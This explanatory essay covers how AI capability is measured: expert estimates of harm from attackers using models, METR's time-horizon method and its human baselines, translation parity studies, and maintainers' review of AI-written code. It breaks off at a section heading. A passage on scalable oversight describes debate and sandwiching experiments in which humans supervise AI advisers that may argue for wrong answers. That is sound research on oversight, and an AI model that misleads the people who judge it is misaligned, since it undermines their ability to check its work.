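
An AI model's score on a hacking benchmark does not measure how much harm criminals would do with the model. One way to estimate that harm is to ask experts for the missing numbers. Suppose they estimate that a certain type of criminal group tries to break into companies 500 times a year, that 10% of attempts succeed now, that 20% would succeed with a model that gets this score, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected losses would then rise from $50 million a year to $100 million. If the true success rate with the model were 12%, the increase would be $10 million instead of $50 million, so the result depends heavily on the experts' estimate of that rate.

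Cooke's method could show whose guesses to trust if suitable calibration questions exist. Colson and Cooke think expert judgement is best suited to quantities that people could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where experts may be able to draw on results from other species. The success rate of attackers who use a given model is this kind of quantity. The number of attempts is a more doubtful case, because criminals can change their plans when a new model or defence appears, and Colson and Cooke relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

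The easiest calibration questions to write are about how forthcoming models will score on benchmarks. They are plentiful, and their answers arrive within months. But a person can be excellent at predicting scores and know little about crime. Questions about past attacks, such as how often intruders who reached a company's network went on to steal data, would test knowledge of attackers, but mostly of how they behaved when their tools were weaker.

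Experiments that give people a model and measure what they achieve come closest to supplying the missing number. For example, experts forecast how novices would do in a laboratory trial, and their forecasts could be checked when the trial ended. Such questions could also expose the curse of knowledge, since an expert who kept overestimating novices would score worse. But these experiments are expensive, so a panel might have only two or three relevant ones to draw on, and the example above shows that a single question can matter a lot even when there are ten.

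Questions about more distant events are harder to score. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. They suggest tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce some.

Checking forecasts for consistency can sometimes expose errors before the outcome is known. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap may be reasonable, because employers could take a long time to adopt machines that already work. But framing a question differently without changing the definition could also shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years, and two estimates of the same date that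 far apart cannot both be right.

Probably none of these checks can test forecasts of very rare disasters. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, finding out whether the figure should have been 1 in 100 would take a few hundred comparable forecasts, which nobody has. An expert's good record on everyday questions is some reason to listen to her about rare disasters, but it doesn't show whether her estimates of such small probabilities are accurate.

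Organisers can give each expert different weights for different testable parts of an estimate. They could weight security specialists by their answers about attackers and model evaluators by their answers about benchmarks, since few people know both subjects well. Studies that use the classical model usually calculate the equal-weighted result too. Publishing it alongside the performance-weighted result would let readers see how much an estimate of AI risk depends on how the organisers weighted the experts.

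## Whose performance counts as the human baseline

An evaluator can give people the same tasks as the AI system and compare the results, instead of relying on experts' estimates. The verdict then depends on who these baseliners are, what they know about the work beforehand and how the evaluator treats failed attempts. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). This means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

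### How human times become a capability score

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take many hours. The method has four steps:

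1. People attempt each task. The researchers discard the failed attempts and average the times of the successful ones, which gives the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon.

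The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model's odds are 4 to 1 on a half-hour task (an 80% chance), even on a two-hour task, and 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task (20%). The models in the study needed tasks four to six times shorter to reach 80% success than to reach 50%.

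The average in the first step is a geometric mean. Suppose one baseliner finishes in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. METR drops the third and records √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average of the two successful times would be 2.5 hours. Counting the third attempt as more than six hours would raise the figure further. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer.

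Dropping failures matters more, because people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks (286 of 558 succeeded). Kwa and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that many failures had little to do with difficulty. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to abandon a hard task and start another. But people who succeed at a hard task are probably faster than those who fail, so the recorded lengths are likely too short, especially for the longest tasks, and would make the models look less capable than they are.

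When Kwa and colleagues scored the human baseliners the same way as the models, the humans had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily worse at these tasks than a professional with a whole working day.

### Who METR's baseliners are

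The baseliners are professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They receive the same instructions as the models and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Their level of experience is ordinary for practitioners, but they are probably better than average. Kwa thinks the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

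The baseliners lack context, meaning knowledge of the particular project. An employee who has worked on a program for two years knows where things are and what went wrong last time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, compares the baseliners to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. The sample is small, with about four attempts for a typical task according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The direction of the bias is harder to establish, because unusually able baseliners finish sooner than ordinary programmers would, which shortens the models' horizons, but their lack of context slows them down, which lengthens the horizons.

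The reference population also changes with task length. METR's own employees timed the tasks that take less than a minute, contractors timed most of the longer ones, and researchers estimated the lengths of tasks without usable times. For seven machine-learning research tasks, METR fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score baseliners reached in about that time.

### Contractors against maintainers

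Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of context in a small experiment. They compared the maintainers of one of METR's code repositories with outside contractors from the baseliner pool on real tasks from that repository. Maintainers graded the results by whether they would accept the code, and a score of 1 meant they would accept it as it stood.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
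|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of a job that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. These four attempts are all the data, and one used a slightly different version of the job. The grade of 0.25 means the maintainers would have required changes before accepting the work, so the lowest ratio is too low. The longest job took a maintainer nearly four hours, and no contractor has a recorded time for it.

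If the range is roughly right, readers can convert a time horizon from one group to the other by dividing it by 5 and by 18.

| Horizon in contractor time | In maintainer time, if contractors take 5 times as long | In maintainer time, if they take 18 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 8 hours | 96 minutes | 27 minutes |

A model that can do "two-hour tasks" may therefore save a maintainer less than half an hour on each success.

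The three models in the experiment, all from 2024, did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. None of them managed to add the comments to the ten files in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer did it in five minutes. Contractors' times can predict a model's success even though contractors and models struggled with different things. Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques used in the code, while the models knew these well but struggled with the size of the project.

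### Why the choice may not change the growth rate

The original study's main finding was that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the conversion table, each doubling in contractor time is also a doubling in maintainer time. If contractors always take the same multiple of a maintainer's time, switching the baseline from contractors to maintainers lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

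The switch would still delay when models reach a given horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and use a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models reach a working month of 167 hours after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Dividing the horizon by 5 adds 2.3 doublings, or about 1.4 years, and dividing it by 18 adds 4.2 doublings, or 2.5 years. Doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. An error in the growth rate therefore matters more for long forecasts than even a large constant-factor error in the human times.

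The multiple is probably not constant, however. A contractor who needs an hour to learn a program will take many times longer than a maintainer on a five-minute job, but that hour hardly matters in a month-long project. Suppose contractors take 16 times as long on short tasks and twice as long on long ones, and that over three years a model's horizon rises from 16 minutes to 16 hours in contractor time. In maintainer time, it rises from 1 minute to 8 hours. The doubling time is then about six months in contractor time and four months in maintainer time. Using people who know the code as the baseline would therefore make models look less capable but also make them appear to improve faster.

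SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real problems in public software projects, offers some evidence for this. Its annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's own baseliners then tried six of the problems. They averaged 32.9 minutes on four that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes, with a midpoint of 3.9 minutes. On the other two, which the annotators had put at one to four hours, with a midpoint of 120 minutes, they averaged 131.6 minutes. Horizons calculated from the annotators' times doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The human times may explain only part of that gap, because the tasks also differed and the baseliners tried very few problems.

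The scale may also be uneven for other reasons. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, human completion time is a very weak predictor of how hard a task is for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible cause is that on many short tasks, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

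### Long tasks and estimated times

Human data are scarcest for the long tasks used to measure the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the new set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. With the new set, the doubling time of models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

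Kwa argues that errors in the human times hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or some 13 doublings. His colleague Tom Cunningham replies that estimates for long tasks could still distort the recent trend. If METR's 16-hour tasks really took eight hours, only one of the 13 doublings would be false, but it would be one of the three between two and 16 hours, which bear on whether progress has sped up.

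Estimates of how long tasks take can be fairly accurate. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, relies on professionals' estimates of the time each task takes. Other experts carried out 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, which is the result of using the 1.82-hour average estimate for all 480 tasks instead.) Correcting an error of that size would reduce a two-hour horizon to about 1.6 hours, a small change compared with the difference between contractors and maintainers.

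The time estimates in *APEX-Agents* were too long, while contractors took about eight times as long as the SWE-bench annotators estimated on the easiest problems, so no single correction would fix both. Professionals may be better at predicting how long their peers will take than how long people new to a project will. Accuracy on tasks of one or two hours also doesn't show that anyone can estimate a task of several days.

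Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. Lee points out that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with too few failures to set an upper bound. Early in the year, a METR researcher guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks to measure them. Four human attempts at one 100-hour task would take 400 hours, about a sixth of all the human time in the original study.

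In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Completion time is a poor measure of such work because a person can spend a week on a useless design.

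### The best researcher as the baseline

*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. The P-Zero Research team recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers and the AI models separately designed experiments on eight machine-learning problems, and the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that takes the best human 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

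The best human attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried. If each researcher has a one-in-four chance of doing outstanding work, the best of two attempts will be outstanding 44% of the time and the best of five 76% of the time. *TasteVal* had an average of three researchers per task. Opus 5.5's score, averaged over six runs of each task, beat the best human attempt, which is stronger evidence than beating the human average would be. The model was also far cheaper, at $282 a run against $9,123 for a human.

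This baseline works for judging whether AI could speed up research at a leading laboratory, where the strongest people decide which experiments to run. But the researchers could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the result does not compare the model with a researcher who has that help. The researchers also had a clear score to aim at. When the team hid the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and no researcher tried the harder version, so the effect on human scores is unknown.

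### From crowd worker to expert committee

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed several kinds of people, rather than just one, on the same scale as AI models. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that combines results from many tests into one capability score, and entered groups of people as if they were models.

| Group | Capability score | Nearby AI models |
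|---|---|---|
| Average human, mostly online crowd workers | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

GPT-5, from August 2025, was the strongest model in the data, so the table does not show where the leading models of late 2026 would rank. In the table, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 both outperform the average human, but only GPT-5 outperforms the domain expert.

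The positions of the human groups are less certain than the decimals suggest. Most groups had results from only two to four tests. One of the skilled generalists' results, on hard mathematics problems, came from a single doctoral student in computer science. The order in the table also depends on leaving out eight of the 38 tests, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, while the better-educated groups had mostly taken hard science tests. The method treats whatever is hard for AI as hard in general, so it gave the crowd workers too much credit. Comparing the groups properly would require giving them all the same tests.

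GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is one of the few tests that both experts and non-experts have taken. People with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 81.2%, and skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%. A separate group of experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that leading models scored about 75% in December 2024, so whether AI had reached expert level then depended on which expert group was the baseline. By October 2025 the models scored about 85%, higher than both groups, so the human scores are now mainly of historical interest.

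### Choosing between newcomers and insiders

The case for using METR's contractors is that they start with the same instructions as the model and know as little about the project. If one side had two years of experience with the code, the comparison would measure memory of that code as well as skill. Contractors are also easier to recruit in large numbers than maintainers, because few people maintain any given program. And they are the right comparison for a client who would otherwise hire a freelancer for a self-contained job.

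A company deciding whether AI can take over its employees' work should care more about how those employees perform, because their context is part of what it pays for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them met the standard expected of Epoch's employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's own index of AI capability.

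OpenAI's internal results also look modest beside METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. Eight months before October, Opus 4.6 already had an even chance of completing 12-hour tasks in METR's tests. Context could explain much of this difference, since 12 contractor hours correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for a maintainer if the ratios of 5 to 18 hold for longer tasks. But the two organisations used different models, and research inside a company is less tidy than a test with automatic marking, so the match between OpenAI's results and the adjusted METR figure may be a coincidence.

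A drawback of using insiders as baseliners is that their advantage may be temporary. A new employee acquires context over weeks, and a company can give a model documents, past discussions and access to its code. A model that loses to an insider on its first day might do much better with the same preparation. The fairest test for an employer would therefore give the model whatever context a new employee could get and compare it with both newcomers and insiders. If METR timed both groups on a few dozen tasks, including some that last several days, it could also measure how the ratio of their times changes with task length.

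## Who grades the outputs: experts, working practitioners or lay raters

A program marks METR's tasks as passed or failed, but no program can determine whether a translation reads well or whether a software team should keep a piece of code. People have to judge such work, and their training can change the verdict. Machine translation researchers debated whether evaluators' training mattered in 2018, when Microsoft reported that its system had matched professional translators.

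### The 2018 claim of parity with human translators

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft had their system translate Chinese news into English and asked bilingual crowd workers to score single sentences from 0 to 100. The machine's scores did not differ significantly from a professional translator's, which was how the team had defined "human parity." Careless grading makes this standard easier to meet, because random errors in the scores hide real differences.

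In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) suspected that three features of the test had favoured the machine. The graders had no known training in translation. They saw the sentences in random order, so they could not notice mistakes that only show up in context. Half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and so easier for a machine to translate. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) extended this work, and together the two papers show what happens when each feature changes.

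| Change to the test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators replace non-experts | Human 1.32, machine 0.94 (not significant) | Human 2.25, machine 1.20 (significant) |
| Graders see whole articles instead of single sentences | 41% prefer the human, 50% the machine (not significant) | 52% prefer the human, 37% the machine (significant) |
| Original Chinese texts replace texts translated from English | Human 0.77, machine 1.06 (not significant) | Human 1.94, machine 1.20 (significant) |

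The scores without percentage signs come from TrueSkill, a method that turns many pairwise comparisons into one rating per competitor, much like chess ratings. The percentages show professional translators' preferences when they judged accuracy.

To measure the effect of expertise, Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three non-experts rank the same translations of 299 sentences. The non-experts were bilingual language-technology researchers. The professionals put the human translation further ahead of Microsoft's, and they agreed with each other more often. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.254, compared with 0.130 among the non-experts. Kappa is

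κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so it is 0 for graders who agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for graders who always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time, the professionals agreed about 55% of the time and the non-experts about 48%. Both figures are low.

Two professionals are too few to show how professionals in general differ from non-experts. Läubli and colleagues report the same experiment, so their paper is not independent confirmation. However, both papers cite an earlier study in 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected them less.

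The graders' lack of expertise was probably not the main reason for the parity result. When professional translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they had no significant preference either. In one article, Microsoft's system translated the name of a festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A grader who sees only one of these sentences may not notice anything wrong. The choice of texts also mattered. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the original scores from Microsoft's crowd workers on a fairer set, only texts first written in Chinese, and found that the human translation was significantly better.

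The quality of the human translation mattered too. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second professional translation, which an editor had heavily reworked to make the English more natural. This version had lost some of the meaning, and professional graders no longer considered the human translation significantly more accurate than the machine's.

### What recent translation evaluations find

By 2025 professional translators had lost their lead over machines in many languages, even in tests that avoid some of these flaws. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the field's annual contest, which now uses whole documents first written in the source language. Human translations reached the top group, where no system was significantly better, in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5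 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those 15 pairs.

The graders' backgrounds differed between languages, and sorting the results by background produces a striking pattern.

| Graders | Language pairs | Pairs with the human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| University groups that included researchers and students | 3 | 0 |
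| Bilingual crowd workers with a good record | 6 | 1 |

Professional graders may still notice strengths in human translation that others overlook, but they also graded different language pairs. Their pairs include Estonian and Icelandic, in which the best machine translations scored several points below the human one. Professionals also do not always prefer the human translation, since the group that ranked it first for Japanese ranked it about eleventh for Chinese.

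A comparison within one language pair avoids that problem. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups regrade English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, seven by machines and one by a person. One group consisted of in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English and did not need a degree or experience in translation. The other consisted of 13 professional translators, who had relevant degrees, had passed a practical test and worked without time pressure.

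| | Contest graders | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Quality levels they could distinguish among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The in-house evaluators followed nearly the same procedure as the contest graders but marked five times as many errors. Careful selection and more time can therefore make a large difference even without professional training. The difference between the in-house evaluators and the professionals is harder to interpret, because the professionals earned twice as much per hour and also used a more detailed marking scheme. Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have the same people try every scheme.

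Marking more errors does not prove that a grader is right. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the contest graders had marked, which suggests that the contest graders' main fault was missing errors. But the professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators had marked, so either the professionals overlooked some or the in-house evaluators objected to acceptable wording.

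The professionals rated the best machine above the human translator for accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) but below the human for fluency (84.1 to 87.1). On a score that combined both kinds of error, the human and the two best machines were statistically tied. These systems date from 2024, so machines may have closed the fluency gap since then. Even then, a company might have chosen the machine to translate a safety manual, while a publisher might have chosen the human to translate a novel.

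How the outputs are presented can also change the result. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators graded ten English-to-Japanese translations. The human translation came fifth when graders saw one version at a time and third when they saw three side by side.

### Maintainers as graders of AI-written code

Software projects already have working practitioners as graders. Maintainers decide whether to add a proposed change to the project's code, and they have to maintain the code afterward. In March 2026, METR compared maintainers' decisions with the grading in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a fix as correct if the repaired program passes automated tests.

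Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and said whether they would accept each one or ask for improvements. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests reject good work. The tests rarely did, since maintainers would have accepted a failing change for only one of the 27 problems involved.

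As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written any of the changes. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

The control shows that not every rejection can be blamed on the AI, because maintainers also turned down about a third of the human work that their own projects had once accepted. They judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR concludes that personal judgement plays a part in the final decision. Standards may also have changed over the years, and the reviewers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. An AI that wrote exactly like the projects' human contributors would score about 68% under these graders, so 100% is the wrong target.

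METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

normalised score = model's acceptance rate / 0.68

Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 58% of problems, and maintainers would accept its work on 23%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Normalising raises the 23% to 34%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. METR's actual average gap was 34.9 points before normalising and 24.2 after, so about a third of the apparent shortfall came from how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were with everyone. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after this adjustment, but its averages imply a little over 40%.

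The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. It also depends on a control group of only 47 changes, so the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. In the example, the normalised gap would then be between 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. The gap is still clearly above zero, but reporting it to a decimal place overstates how precisely its size is known.

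Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Automated tests can miss all of these faults, though wordiness and ignored conventions matter mainly to the people who maintain the code. A user who only wants the bug fixed might reasonably prefer the test results to the maintainer's judgment.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt at each task, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and it suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but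 the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best at their release.

Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree. An evaluator who wants a practitioner's verdict needs at least a control group like METR's, and preferably two reviewers for some of the work.

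### When expert and lay readers prefer different writing

Maintainers are experts on their code and also use the verdict. In fiction, these roles are usually separate, because most readers of novels are not trained writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked writers from graduate creative writing programmes and several AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They then had 159 readers, some with similar training to the writers and some without, compare the passages without knowing their origin.

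When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, but lay readers had no clear preference. A publisher's choice of readers could therefore have determined whether AI seemed far behind human writers or competitive with them.

The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works. The experts preferred this model's passages on both measures, and lay readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI. This suggests that the experts' earlier judgments did not simply reflect loyalty to human writing. The extra training removed many of the clichés typical of AI prose, which the experts had apparently been quicker than lay readers to notice or dislike.

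The lay readers' first verdict is valid evidence of what they enjoyed, even if experts find the stories full of clichés. When measuring whether people will want to read AI fiction, lay readers are the reference population, and experts can only predict what they will think. A reader who knows an author well can better judge whether a passage captures that author's style. Evaluating a translation involves both kinds of question, because any native speaker can say whether the text reads naturally, but only someone who knows the source language can tell whether it is accurate.

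### Whether help can bring non-experts to expert verdicts

Lay graders might judge technical questions well enough if they had the right help. Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI test this with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with the model's help, without consulting the experts. The researchers then check the non-experts' answers against the experts'.

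Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. They did better than the assistant alone or unaided participants, but still fell short of experts on the exam questions. People could evidently catch some of the assistant's mistakes without knowing the answers.

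Debate is a more structured kind of help, in which two debaters who know the material argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge can recognise the better case without being able to build it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

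In an earlier experiment with short written debates, however, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that judges did no better with the arguments than without them. Even the successful experiments are a limited guide to choosing graders, because their "experts" were people or models that had read the story, and debaters could often support a claim by quoting it. A translator's sense that a phrase sounds slightly off, or a maintainer's sense that some code will cause trouble next year, is much harder to support with a quotation.

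Experts can also give graders written instructions about what to look for. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,456 passages that most leading systems translate badly. The contributor of each passage wrote a correct translation and one or more rules for checking others. In one English example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The usual Czech word for "nurse" implies a woman, so under the rule graders should reject it. A grader with this rule can spot a mistake that she might have made herself.

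Twenty-two people fluent in the relevant languages graded 317 of these passages, first without the rules and then with them.

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Best AI system tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gap | 4.4 | 22.7 |

The rules made the human translation's lead five times as large but did not change the order of the seven translations. Part of the increase came from graders catching real mistakes they had overlooked, such as the one about the nurses. Another part may have come from graders deferring to the rules. The same person wrote the rules and the human translation, so the translation was bound to follow them, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that graders and contributors may have disagreed about which features mattered. The passages were also chosen because AI systems fail on them, so the gap does not describe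 ordinary texts.

This experiment did not compare the graders with independent experts, as sandwiching would. A grader who adopts the rule-writer's opinion moves closer to that one expert, which is an improvement only if the expert is right. A fairer test would have one expert write the rules, give them to non-experts, and compare the non-experts' grades with those of other experts who had never seen the rules.

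### The cost and scarcity of expert graders

Expert grading is expensive because experts charge more and take longer. The professional translators in Popov and colleagues' study earned twice the in-house evaluators' hourly wage and spent about two and a half times as long on each passage, so each verdict cost roughly five times as much. At the median pace, grading all 3,976 translated passages once would take about 420 hours of professional work for a single language pair.

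Money doesn't always secure enough qualified evaluators or consistent work from them. METR recruited its four maintainers by cold email, and they covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) describes recruiting professional evaluators through an online platform to mark errors in Japanese-to-English translations. Few of them completed the work, and their markings were inconsistent.

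Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this shortage will get worse as AI improves. Once all models can answer the easy questions, evaluators need harder ones to tell the models apart, and fewer people can write or check those. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications earned 35% to 50% more.

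The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and benefits if people think they are scarce. The higher pay could also compensate for irregular work. Still, the premium rose with difficulty, as it would in a shortage, even after Esposito and Zhang accounted for how long the tasks took.

They add that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones. This is more convincing for writing hard questions than for grading answers. Once an expert has written down that the nurses are men, almost any Czech speaker can grade each new model's translation. Experts therefore achieve more by writing rules than by grading individual answers, provided they can predict what will go wrong. Side-by-side grading also saves time. The translators who compared three Japanese versions at once needed 31% less time per passage than those who saw one at a time, and they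 agreed with each other slightly more.

An evaluator can also ask experts to grade only a random sample. If experts grade 100 of a system's 1,000 answers and approve 66, the true approval rate is probably within about 9 percentage points of 66%. That is precise enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but not to rank two similar ones. Sampling is also a weak way to find rare but serious failures. If one answer in 500 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 100 will include none of those answers about four times in five.

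## What to do when qualified experts disagree about safety

One expert might approve 66 of 100 sampled answers while an equally qualified colleague approves only 50. Developers often average such verdicts, which makes sense if the experts are judging the same thing and making random mistakes. But if they want different things from an AI system, the average is a compromise between their policies, and someone has to decide whether that compromise is a good one.

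### Three psychiatrists with the same instructions

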